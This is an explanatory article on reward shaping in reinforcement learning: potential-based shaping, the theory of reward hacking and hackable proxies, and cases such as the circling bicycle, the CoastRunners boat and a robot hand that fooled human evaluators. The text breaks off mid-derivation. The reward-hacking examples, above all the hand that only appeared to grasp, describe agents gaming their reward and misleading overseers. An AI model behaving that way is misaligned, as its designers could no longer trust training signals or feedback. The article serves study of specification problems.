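# Reward shaping: why reward functions with the same optimal policy can train very different agents

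## What a reward function fixes and what it leaves to learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. The reward function is a formula that assigns numbers to what happens, and training changes the agent's behaviour to increase their total. Engineers use the method for game-playing programs, robots and language models.

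When a task is hard to learn, designers often add rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) trace the idea to B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 proposed building up complex behaviour in animals by guiding them through simple functions. Shaping can greatly speed up learning, but it can also fail badly. Even when two reward functions make exactly the same behaviour best, one may train an agent that does the task while the other trains an agent that circles, stands still or hardly improves.

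### A robot looking for its dock

A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, has to find its way back to its charging dock. Its *state* is its situation, here its position in the flat. Its *actions* are the moves available to it, here one step in any direction. A *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the rule may involve chance, such as turning left at the hall door nine times in ten. If the designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for docking and 0 for everything else, that is a *sparse reward*, one that arrives only when the task is complete. It is also the *task reward*, which specifies what the designer wants before anyone adds anything to help learning.

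The *return* is the total reward of an episode, meaning one run from start to finish. Designers usually *discount* later rewards by multiplying a reward that comes after t earlier moves by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for docking, docking on the tenth move gives a return of 0.9⁹, about 0.39, and docking on the twentieth gives about 0.14, so the shorter route is better. An *optimal policy* is a policy with the highest expected return. There may be several, for instance when two equally short routes lead round the sofa. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the estimated return of taking that action there and acting well afterwards. Ten moves from the dock, a step towards it has a Q-value of 0.39, while a step away adds two moves and has a Q-value of 0.31. A robot with correct Q-values for every state would have nothing left to learn,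 since it could always take the action with the highest Q-value.

An agent has to learn from experience, and its experience depends on its own behaviour. If a robot has made a thousand moves in the bedroom without ever leaving it, and each earned a reward of 0, its data gives it no reason to prefer the door to the wardrobe. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa et al., 2019) found that when an agent uses one approximate function for all its states, this coupling between learning and data can make its performance stall at a series of plateaus. The agent then learns one thing at a time, even when learning several at once would be better.

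Agents do explore, mostly by varying their moves at random. But if reaching the dock takes twenty correct choices in a row, each between two moves, random choice succeeds about once in a million attempts. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) argues that an agent that explores short-sightedly is unlikely ever to learn an optimal policy, because an action that earns nothing and teaches nothing immediately can still be worth taking for where it leads. Rolling into an empty hall is one such action.

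So the designer adds a bonus, say 0.1 for every move that brings the robot closer to the dock. The *shaped reward* is the task reward plus such bonuses, and the agent trains on the sum. It now receives a reward for its first step towards the door. *NFQ2.0* (2025) studies CartPole, the standard exercise in which a moving cart controls a hinged pole. It reports that the same system "becomes of a completely different difficulty" under different cost functions (a cost is a reward with the sign reversed), above all when the costs lead the agent towards the goal. But a bonus meant to help can also change which behaviour is best. *NFQ2.0* warns that a policy that gets quickly to some height might collect lower average costs than one that takes longer to reach that height but arrives sooner in the target area.

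### Five policies in a row

In a toy example, an agent has five possible policies, numbered 0 to 4 in a row, and the designer wants policy 4. The agent starts at policy 0. At each step, it moves to a neighbouring policy if that policy has a higher return, and otherwise stays where it is. This is a greatly simplified version of *policy-gradient* methods, which also adjust a policy in small steps towards higher return.

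| Returns of policies 0 to 4 | Best policy | Where the learner ends | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 4 | Learns the task |
| 0, 3, 2, 1, 4 | 4 | 1 | Local optimum |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4 | 0 | Plateau |
| 0, 1, 2, 5, 4 | 3 | 3 | Changed optimum |

If policies 0 to 4 have returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, every step raises the return and the learner reaches policy 4. If the returns are 0, 3, 2, 1, 4, the learner moves to policy 1 and stops, because policies 0 and 2 both have lower returns. It never reaches policy 4, the best policy, which is three steps away. Policy 1 is a *local optimum*, a behaviour that every small change makes worse even though a more distant behaviour is better.

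The returns 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 include a *plateau*, a region where small changes in behaviour hardly change the return, so nothing pushes the learner in any direction. If it drifted at random whenever its neighbours tied, it would need ten moves on average to reach policy 4. In a row of 101 policies, it would need nearly ten thousand to reach the last one. A real agent's policies vary in thousands or billions of directions at once, rather than along a single row.

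If the returns are instead 0, 1, 2, 5, 4, the learner climbs to policy 3 and correctly stops there, because policy 3 now has the highest return. The learning worked perfectly, but the reward function ranks a policy the designer did not want above all the others. This report calls that failure a *changed optimum*.

Policy 4 is best whether the returns of policies 0 to 4 are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4; 0, 3, 2, 1, 4; or 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, but the learner reaches it only with the first set. In general, reward functions that share an optimal policy agree on which policy ranks first but can rank the others differently, and a learner spends nearly all its time among the others. Five policies with five different returns can be ranked in 120 ways. Of these rankings, 24 put policy 4 first, and exactly one of the 24 leads this learner from policy 0 to policy 4. A learner that could jump three places, or that started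 at policy 3, would reach policy 4 under more of them, so success depends on both the reward function and the learner.

### How much a shared best policy leaves open

The freedom below the top has an exact description. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out every change of reward that preserves the optimal policies of a given environment. In plain form, the recipe begins with any number Ψ(s) for each state s, to serve as the state's new value. The rewards must then satisfy

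E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

where R₂ is the new reward function, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the possible next states. Equality must hold for the actions that were optimal before, and for no others. Every reward function that fits the recipe has the same optimal policies as the old one, and every reward function with the same optimal policies fits the recipe. The result assumes finitely many states and actions, a fixed environment and a fixed discount factor below 1.

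The formula requires the other actions to fall short but doesn't limit by how much, and this matters for learning. If Ψ is zero everywhere, optimal actions earn 0 on average, and the designer can choose any penalty for each mistake. For example, the vacuum cleaner could get a penalty of 0.001 for each idle move in the bedroom and 1,000 for each wrong turn in the hall. The best route to the dock stays the same. But a robot that stays in the bedroom forever loses only 0.01 in total (at γ = 0.9), while a half-trained robot that leaves and makes one wrong turn may lose hundreds. Staying in the bedroom is therefore the better policy for any robot that doesn't yet know the hall, and it keeps the robot from ever learning the hall.

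Preserving the whole ranking of policies is much more demanding. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that two reward functions rank all policies the same way only if they differ by some combination of three changes. These are multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, shifting reward among an action's possible next states without changing its average, and adding potential-based shaping. Shaping of this kind adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′, where the potential Φ(s) is a number assigned to each state. Because learning algorithms often aren't guaranteed to find the best policy, Skalse and colleagues suggest in the 2023 paper that it may be prudent to preserve the entire ranking.

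A bonus that preserves the optimal policies for every possible task reward also preserves the ranking of all policies. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short argument. Such a bonus must preserve the optimal policies even when the task reward is zero everywhere, in which case all policies are optimal. All policies must therefore earn the same return from the bonus alone, and adding the same amount to every return cannot change any ranking. So if a bonus preserves the optimal policies for one task reward but reorders the other policies, it must change the optimal policies for some other task reward.

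Reward functions that rank policies identically can still lead to different learning. The learner in the row of five reads exact returns off a list, whereas a real agent estimates them from a limited number of noisy episodes. Its learning therefore depends on the timing and spread of rewards. For example, a policy-gradient learner gets little information about how to improve when all its attempts earn nearly the same return. This is why potential-based shaping is useful. As *Reward Shaping* points out, it leaves every policy exactly as far below the optimum as before, but it can give the agent feedback long before the task is complete.

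### Rewards that rank a pair of policies in opposite orders

If two reward functions rank policies differently, a step that improves the agent under one may make it worse under the other. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked how often two reward functions avoid this. They use "reward hacking" to mean that optimising a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, leads to poor performance under the true reward. They call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if the functions rank some two policies in opposite orders. In shaping, the task reward corresponds to the true reward and the shaped reward to the proxy.

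In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two cleaning plans in the opposite order from the true reward, as long as each plan either definitely cleans a room or definitely leaves it. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the order can reverse. Cleaning just the attic then scores 1 under the proxy, and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, but their true rewards are 1 and 2.

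Even the milder proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act randomly, as an exploring agent does. Under the proxy that pays for attic and bedroom, a robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing earns 0.5, while a robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0. Under the true reward they earn 0.5 and 1, so the two reward functions rank the robots in opposite orders.

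Their main theorem predicts this. If two reward functions never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, over the set of all policies, including randomized ones, then either they rank every policy identically or one of them makes all policies tie. A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the policy's discounted visit count, so each reward function defines a direction of improvement in the space of visit counts. Unless two reward functions define the same direction, some change in visit counts raises the return under one and lowers it under the other.

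The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, where the agent can reach every state and the reward depends only on the current step. It also requires a set of policies in which a small enough change to any policy, in any direction, gives another policy in the set. The policies within a given margin of optimal form such a set, however small the margin, and so do nearly deterministic policies. Two rewards can therefore have the same optimal policy and still rank some pair of near-optimal policies in opposite orders.

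Skalse and colleagues showed that, for a finite set of policies, every reward function has another that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair. The second function only turns some strict preferences into ties or ties into strict preferences. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added a missing condition: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Along a line, any reward that does not tie all the policies either rises or falls throughout, so two such rewards either agree on every pair or reverse every pair.

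*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the definition of an unhackable proxy is clearly too restrictive because it admits only the true reward up to scaling. The theorem implies something close to this when the definition covers all policies, and the 2022 paper concedes that its definition is arguably too strict. If the proxy and the true reward rank two policies in opposite orders, this does harm only if training passes through those policies. A robot learning to wash dishes, for example, is unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change. Still, the theorem rules out a reward that differs in substance from the task reward and can never lead any learner the wrong way. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular learner goes wrong. In the study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt that the 2022 paper cites, hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

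### Telling a changed optimum from a stuck learner

When a trained agent does something its designer did not intend, the designer can narrow down the cause by comparing the returns of the observed and intended behaviour under the shaped reward. If the observed behaviour has a higher return, the optimum has changed. If it has a lower return, the learner is stuck or slow and has not reached the better behaviour.

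Suppose the vacuum cleaner, one step from its dock, backs away and comes forward again, over and over. An onlooker can't tell from this behaviour alone whether the robot has failed to learn what its reward favours or has learned it correctly. Docking ends the episode. With γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 0.1 for each move closer, docking at once is worth 1.1, while shuttling forever is worth 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …), or about 0.47, so the robot has failed to learn. If the bonus is 0.5 instead, docking is worth 1.5 and shuttling 2.37, so the robot is doing what its reward favours. The same is true if the bonus stays at 0.1 but γ is 0.99, because shuttling is then worth 4.97 and docking still 1.1.

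Even in famous examples, an agent's behavior is a poor guide to whether its policy is optimal under the reward it was trained on. A standard illustration of reward hacking is a boat in a racing game that spins in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track. Skalse and colleagues cite this example among others, and caution that not all such examples are optimal even under the proxy reward.

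If the observed behaviour scores lower than the intended behaviour, the learner has fallen short of the best policy, but the intended behaviour may not be the best either. In the earlier row of five policies, numbered 0 to 4, the returns are 0, 3, 2, 5 and 4. The learner gets stuck at policy 1, whose return of 3 is below the intended policy's 4. But policy 3 has the highest return, 5, and a stronger learner that got past policy 2 would settle there. The comparison also can't distinguish a stuck learner from a slow one, which requires training longer or starting the agent somewhere else.

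The distinction matters for the *specification problem*, the difficulty of writing an objective whose pursuit yields what the designer intended. If the reward changes the optimal policy, the specification has failed in the full sense. A better learner makes this worse by pursuing the wrong objective more thoroughly, so the designer has to change the reward. If the optimal policy is unchanged but the learner gets stuck, the reward correctly defines the best behavior but doesn't adequately guide the learner to it. Better exploration, a different starting point, or another reward with the same optimum may then fix the problem.

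A designer who mistakes a changed optimum for slow learning will train the agent longer and get more of the wrong behaviour. The opposite mistake, treating a stuck learner as a sign of a bad specification, leads the designer to rewrite a sound objective and perhaps introduce a wrong optimum. It helps to distinguish the true underlying reward, used to judge the policy, from the designed reward, used to train the agent, as *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) does in its notation. An agent's return under the designed reward can climb throughout training while its return under the true reward stays at zero, and a designer who plots only the designed return will not notice.

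## The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright while riding it to a goal 1,000 metres away. The first reward they tried for riding to the goal produced an agent that circled near the start. A year later, three researchers at Berkeley found a rule for adding rewards that cannot cause this failure.

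### Balancing and steering

Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* describes the balancing problem on the same bicycle. At each time step the agent receives five numbers: the angle and angular velocity of the handlebars, and the angle, angular velocity and angular acceleration of the bicycle's lean. It then chooses how hard to twist the handlebars and how far to shift its weight to one side, which gives nine possible actions. The reward is −1 if the bicycle falls and 0 otherwise. To solve the problem, the agent must stay up for 1,000 seconds, during which it covers 2.8 kilometres.

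Both papers use Sarsa(λ), a learning algorithm that keeps an estimated Q-value for each action in each state. After every move, it shifts the estimate for that move part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted Q-value of the next action. The parameter λ controls how much of each correction also goes to earlier moves. With Randløv's settings (γ = 0.99, λ = 0.95), a move made 11 steps before a fall gets about half as large a correction as the last move. Correcting earlier moves matters on a bicycle because the mistake that causes a fall usually comes some time before it.

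The balancing reward does not depend on direction, so a bicycle that stays up for 2.8 kilometres may end up anywhere. Reaching the goal takes about six minutes of riding at that speed, and the agent must stay upright and hold its course throughout. Steering is also harder than it looks. *It takes two neurons to ride a bicycle* explains that to turn right, a rider must first push the handlebars to the left so that the bicycle leans to the right. A beginner rewarded only for arriving would almost never receive the reward.

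Randløv and Alstrøm's first reward gave the agent a bonus whenever it headed for the goal, but no penalty when it headed the other way. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their report that the agent kept circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They add that their reward function was rewarding this behaviour.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the bonus is one point for each metre closer to the goal. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, the bicycle gets 40 metres closer during one half of the lap and 40 metres further away during the other. The agent gains 40 points on the first half and loses none on the second. Riding straight to the goal earns points about three times as fast, but the ride ends after 1,000 metres, with 1,000 points. The circling bicycle reaches that total after 25 laps, or about 19 minutes, and can keep earning points.

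Randløv and Alstrøm fixed the reward by penalizing the agent for heading away from the goal as well. They also split the learning into stages, with one network for balance and a second for steering, and the agent learned to reach the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) discuss this case in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, alongside a soccer-playing agent. Its designers had added a reward for touching the ball, since a player needs the ball to score. Parr (2024) recounts in *Shaping* that the agent learned to "vibrate" at the ball, touching it continually without ever trying to score. Each touch left it in position for another, while a shot at goal would have sent the ball away.

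In Parr's version of the bicycle story, the bonus was for balancing, and the agent circled because turning towards the goal risked a fall. In Randløv and Alstrøm's own account, the bonus was for progress. A bonus for balancing could still fail in much the same way, because the agent would receive a reward for every moment upright and reaching the goal would end those rewards.

### A lap that makes a profit

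Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four states with the goal at the end. Each step between the states, in either direction, has a reward of −1, and the final step into the goal has a reward of 100. There is no discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every step between states that leads towards the goal.

Now let the agent take two steps forward and two steps back.

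| Step | Task reward | With +3 for steps towards the goal | With −3 for steps away as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Forward | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Whole lap | −4 | 2 | −4 |

With the bonus alone, each lap earns 2. Riding straight to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106, while an agent that goes back and forth earns 108 in 54 laps. A larger goal reward only increases the number of laps needed to earn more than the direct route. With a goal reward of a million, that number would be a little over 500,000.

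By the test from the previous section, this is a changed optimum and the agent is not stuck.

If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step away from the goal, a lap earns −4, as it did under the task reward. The direct ride still earns 106.

As in the vacuum cleaner example, the best policy depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, endless laps under the first bonus are worth about 52 and the direct ride about 103, so an agent that kept doing laps would be stuck on a worse policy. Laps become the better choice once γ exceeds about 0.995.

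This leaves some doubt about whether the reward function changed the optimal policy for the actual bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm's remark that the reward function rewarded the circles fits a changed optimum, and later writers have read the case that way. But the remark shows only that circling earned reward, and a heavily discounting agent would have done better to keep heading for the goal. Circles may also be easier for a novice to ride than a straight line. Whether or not the optimum changed, the designers' mistake was to reward progress toward the goal without penalizing movement away from it.

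### Bonuses that cancel

Penalizing steps away from the goal works because the bonuses and penalties then add up to zero over a lap. Ng and colleagues turned this into a general rule.

If we ignore discounting and require the bonuses to cancel around every closed loop, any two routes from state A to state B must give the same total bonus, because each forms a closed loop with the same way back. The designer can therefore set one state to zero and label every other state s with its potential Φ(s), the total bonus collected on the way there. The bonus for a single move from s to s′ is then Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Potential works like height, in that hikers who return to their starting point have climbed exactly as far as they have descended, whatever route they took. In Klassen's row of states, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9.

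With discounting, simple differences in potential no longer cancel over a round trip. Take two neighbouring states with potentials 0 and 3, and γ = 0.9. Stepping up gives a reward of 3, and stepping back down one move later gives −3, which is discounted to −2.7. Each round trip therefore has a net gain of 0.3. This gain appears when practitioners leave the discount factor out of the shaping reward, which Parr notes they sometimes do.

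The potential-based rule closes the gap by discounting the potential of the state the agent enters:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Stepping up now gives a reward of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Stepping down still gives −3, which is discounted to −2.7 because it comes one move later, so the round trip adds up to zero.

The same cancellation happens along any path. Over N moves, from s₀ to s_N, the discounted bonuses add up to

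[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) from the second cancels with the third, and so on. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only the two ends remain:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, whether or not the agent rides in circles.

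### The proof through Q-values

Ng and colleagues proved the result with Q-values, and Klassen sets out the steps. Write Q*(s, a) for the Q-value of action a in state s when the agent acts optimally afterwards. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which an action's value is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)].

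Here R is the task reward, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then, inside the brackets, add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again, placing the subtracted part inside the maximum:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward, so the values Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) satisfy the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. With γ below 1, that equation has only one solution, so these values are the optimal Q-values under the shaped reward.

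Within any one state, then, shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from every action's Q-value. If two actions are worth 50 and 47 and the state's potential is 10, they become worth 40 and 37, so the first is still better by 3. Klassen adds that the same subtraction applies to the values of any policy, so a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the task.

### What necessity means

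Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a bonus does not have the potential-based form, adding it changes the optimal policy in at least one environment with the same states and actions.

Bonuses that aren't potential-based can still be safe in particular tasks. In Klassen's row, a bonus of b for each step towards the goal gives a lap a total reward of 2b − 4, so laps lose reward if b is below 2. A bonus of 1 would be safe there, although it isn't potential-based. But if the penalty for each step were 0.25 instead of 1, the same bonus would give each lap a net reward of 1. A designer who knows a task's penalties and possible movements can use other bonuses safely, while potential-based bonuses don't require that knowledge. The recipe that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues derived in 2023 covers exactly which changes are safe in a given environment.

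The theorem also concerns only which policies are best, and a badly chosen potential can make them harder to find. If the potentials in the row ran 9, 6, 3, 0, the agent would receive a bonus for each step away from the goal. The best policy would still be to ride to the goal, but an untrained agent's early rewards would favor riding away from it. Parr warns that a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, though the damage is limited because the optimal policy does not change. Later experiments measured side effects that even a sensible potential can have in practice.

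### Choosing a potential

The ideal potential of a state is its optimal value, the return that an optimal agent would get from there. In Klassen's row, the four states have optimal values of 97, 98, 99 and 100, since each extra step reduces the return by 1. If these values are used as potentials, with 0 for the goal, a step from the first state to the second earns −1 + 98 − 97 = 0. A step back earns −1 + 97 − 98 = −2. The last step, into the goal, earns 100 + 0 − 100 = 0.

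Every correct move immediately earns 0 and every wrong one earns less, so an agent trained on this reward would not need to look ahead. Parr makes the same point about value iteration, which starts with a guess at the value of each state and recalculates until the values settle. If every guess is zero, it finishes after one round, because the optimal values under this shaping are all zero.

Anyone who knows the optimal values has already solved the task, so in practice the designer uses an estimate of them as the potential. The potential then gives the agent prior knowledge. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner whose initial Q-values come from the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards.

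Ng and colleagues tried such estimates in grid worlds, in which an agent moves from square to square. In the first, the start and the goal were in opposite corners, and each step cost 1. An attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Away from the walls the random moves cancel out on average, so an agent heading for the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress per step. The potential was therefore

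Φ₀(s) = −(squares to the goal) / 0.8,

with the distance counted along rows and columns. In a 10 × 10 grid, for example, the start is 18 squares from the goal and has a potential of −22.5. They also tried half this potential, which underestimates the remaining cost by 50 per cent.

The second grid world had four numbered flags, which the agent had to collect in order before going to the goal. That makes five subgoals. If n is the number already achieved and t is a rough estimate of the steps for the whole journey, the potential was

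Φ₀(s) = −t(5 − n − 0.5) / 5.

The 0.5 accounts for an agent on its way to the next subgoal having covered, on average, half the distance. If t is 100, the potential starts at −90 and rises by 20 with each flag. This rewards the agent for each stage without requiring a detailed map of the best route. They also tested a more finely tuned estimate. They found that potentials based on distance and on subgoals could both reduce learning time substantially.

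A subgoal potential would also suit the soccer agent. The designer could give a higher potential to states where the player has the ball. Winning the ball would then earn a bonus, but losing it would bring an equal penalty, apart from discounting, so the agent would gain nothing from repeated touches.

### What happens when an episode stops

The telescoping sum left two terms, γᴺΦ(s_N) and −Φ(s₀). The first vanishes in an endless run, but most training uses episodes that stop at a goal or after a fixed number of steps. In these episodes, the first term remains and depends on where the agent ends up.

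*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states in which a potential-based bonus changes the optimal policy. From a state with potential 0, one action leads to a final state with a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The other leads to a final state with a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The second action is better under the task reward, but under the shaped reward the first earns 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ. The first action therefore becomes optimal for any discount factor γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

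Treating the potential as zero in whatever state the episode stops fixes this imbalance. In the example, the two actions then earn 0 and 100, as they should. In earlier work, Grześ had proposed giving no bonus on the last move instead. He shows that this fails because the same imbalance can arise one move earlier, between the states that lead to the two endings.

In Klassen's row, the goal had the same potential as the state before it, 9. This did no harm because every finished ride ended at the same goal and kept the same 9 points of shaping reward. If the goal has a potential of 0 instead, the last step cancels those 9 points and earns 100 − 9 = 91. The whole ride then earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 91 = 97, the same as its return under the task reward.

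The condition also applies to time limits, where it is easier to overlook. Suppose an episode stops after 50 steps, with the agent next to the goal. On the last step, the correction takes away the 9 points the agent gained by getting there, which it would otherwise keep, even though the state is an ordinary one that other episodes pass through. Grześ points out that the state can keep its usual potential in those episodes. He also extends the argument to several agents learning together, where a leftover potential can create a new Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone.

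Later work has extended the rule to bonuses that do not come from a fixed potential. Designers often reward an agent for reaching situations it has rarely seen, and this novelty bonus changes as the agent learns. In 2024 Grant Forbes and colleagues showed how to convert novelty bonuses into a form that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. In 2025 they proposed a version in which the total bonus can depend on the agent's actions, which potential-based shaping doesn't allow, and tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards.

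### The boat in the lagoon

The best-known agent that went in circles played CoastRunners, a commercial game in which players race motorboats round a course. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company's researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and used the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

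The trained agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets. It turned in a large circle and kept knocking them over, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but the agent still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

OpenAI also reports that the agent scored more by circling than it could have by completing the course in the normal way. This shows, more firmly than in the bicycle's case, that the agent wasn't stuck partway through learning to finish the race. Another behaviour may have scored even higher, but that wouldn't change the diagnosis.

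Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google, wrote in his 2018 essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* that the post had annoyed him because it seemed obvious that an agent with the wrong reward would behave strangely. He conceded that he knew of no more compelling video of the problem. The lesson was already old in 2016, eighteen years after the bicycle. But the people who chose the score as a reward knew the lesson too, and they still didn't see that this score was the wrong reward until they watched the boat.

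*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, attributes the boat's behaviour to bad reward shaping. According to the post, the agent received a shaping reward for hitting the targets, and this changed the optimal policy from finishing the race to going in circles. The post notes that shaping rewards can change the optimal policy when they are not potential-based.

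This suggests that the potential-based rule would have prevented the problem. For example, a designer could set the potential to the number of lagoon targets currently knocked over. Each hit would then add a point and each target that reappeared would subtract one, so the boat would gain nothing by circling.

But the rule needs a task reward to preserve, and here the only reward was the game's score. If the designer replaced the score with potential-based bonuses alone, all policies would earn the same return, so the reward would not favor racing over drifting. If the designer kept the score and added a potential for progress round the course, the optimal policies under the score would stay optimal, and staying in the lagoon would still earn more than racing.

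To use the rule, OpenAI's researchers would first have needed to write a reward for finishing the race. Potential-based bonuses for progress or for hitting targets could then have helped the agent learn without changing the optimal policy. But to write that reward, they needed to notice that the score wasn't the aim, and they didn't. Krakovna and colleagues' diagnosis fits if the targets are there to guide players round a course they already want to finish. But this agent had no other reward, so hitting targets was its task. Unlike the bicycle's designers, who added a flawed bonus to a correct goal, the boat's designers never gave the agent the correct goal.

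Krakovna and colleagues observe that, with this kind of error, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss, leaving the weaker one closer to what the designer wanted. A boat agent not skilled enough to time the reappearing targets might have followed the course, collected what it could and looked like a success.

OpenAI proposed three remedies that rely less on a hand-written reward. The first is to learn from demonstrations. Nearly all human players try to complete the course, so an agent that imitated them would too. The second is to have people judge the agent's episodes. OpenAI thought a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. The third is to train on many similar games and infer from them what the reward should be. Most racing games reward finishing, so the agent might treat finishing as the aim here too.

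These were research directions, and the post reports no test of them on CoastRunners. It also describes how the third could fail. An agent that had played many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might learn that leaving the road never matters much, and apply this in a setting where it does. A neural network that infers the reward may also wrongly assign a high reward to some unusual situations.

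Human feedback has a similar weakness. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand trained to grasp an object using people's judgements of what they saw. The hand instead learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be grasping it.

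## Goal reward against step penalty in a chain of states

In a simple chain of states, two different rewards can rank every policy in the same order, with going straight to the goal as the best. Yet a standard learning algorithm finds the goal within about a hundred moves under one reward and needs about two thousand under the other. This gap grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

The chain has n states in a row, followed by a goal. In each state the agent has two actions, one that moves it forward and one that sends it back to the start. In the first state, going back means staying put. With n = 10, the agent needs ten forward moves in a row to reach the goal. Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, calls such a chain a reset state space.

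### Two rewards, one ranking

The goal reward is 1 for the move that reaches the goal and 0 for every other move. The step penalty is −1 for every move, including the last. An episode ends when the agent arrives. With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

| Moves to the goal | Goal reward | Step penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | −6.51 |
| 12 | 0.31 | −7.18 |
| 50 | 0.006 | −9.95 |
| Never arrives | 0 | −10 |

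Each number on the right is nine times the number on its left, minus 10. In general, an episode of T moves earns γ^(T−1) under the goal reward and −(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) under the step penalty, and

step-penalty return = γ/(1 − γ) × goal-reward return − 1/(1 − γ).

The same formula holds for averages over many episodes, so it also applies to policies that act at random. Both rewards therefore give the same ranking for every pair of policies.

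The goal reward and the step penalty favour the same policy only if returns are discounted. Without discounting, as Koenig points out, the goal reward gives a return of 1 for every arrival, however late, so the agent gains nothing by arriving sooner. The step penalty still favours the shortest route.

Discounting can lead an agent to choose a route where it might get trapped. Koenig and Liu (2000) studied this problem in *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* for robots near staircases and steep slopes. Suppose a robot can reach its goal safely in ten moves, or in two moves with a one-in-ten risk of falling into a trap on the first. At γ = 0.9, the risky route is worth 0.81 under the goal reward and the safe route 0.39. Under the step penalty, they are worth −2.71 and −6.51, so the risky route is better under both rewards. Without discounting, a trapped robot's penalties add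 up without limit, so the safe route is better under the step penalty.

### Waiting for ten heads in a row

Like the Sarsa(λ) used for the bicycle, Q-learning updates a table of Q-values after every move, but it uses the highest Q-value in the next state instead of the Q-value of the next action. In a chain without chance events, the learning rate can be set to 1, so that the reward plus this discounted Q-value replaces the old entry.

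Suppose every Q-value starts at zero and the agent always takes the action with the higher Q-value, breaking ties at random. Under the goal reward, each early update gives 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so every choice remains a tie and the agent wanders at random until it reaches the goal. Koenig adds that an agent that broke ties in a fixed order could loop forever.

Reaching the goal at random is like tossing a coin until it shows n heads in a row. Write E(n) for the average number of tosses. The player first needs n − 1 heads in a row, then tosses once more, and half the time has to start again:

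E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + E(n)/2, so E(n) = 2E(n − 1) + 2.

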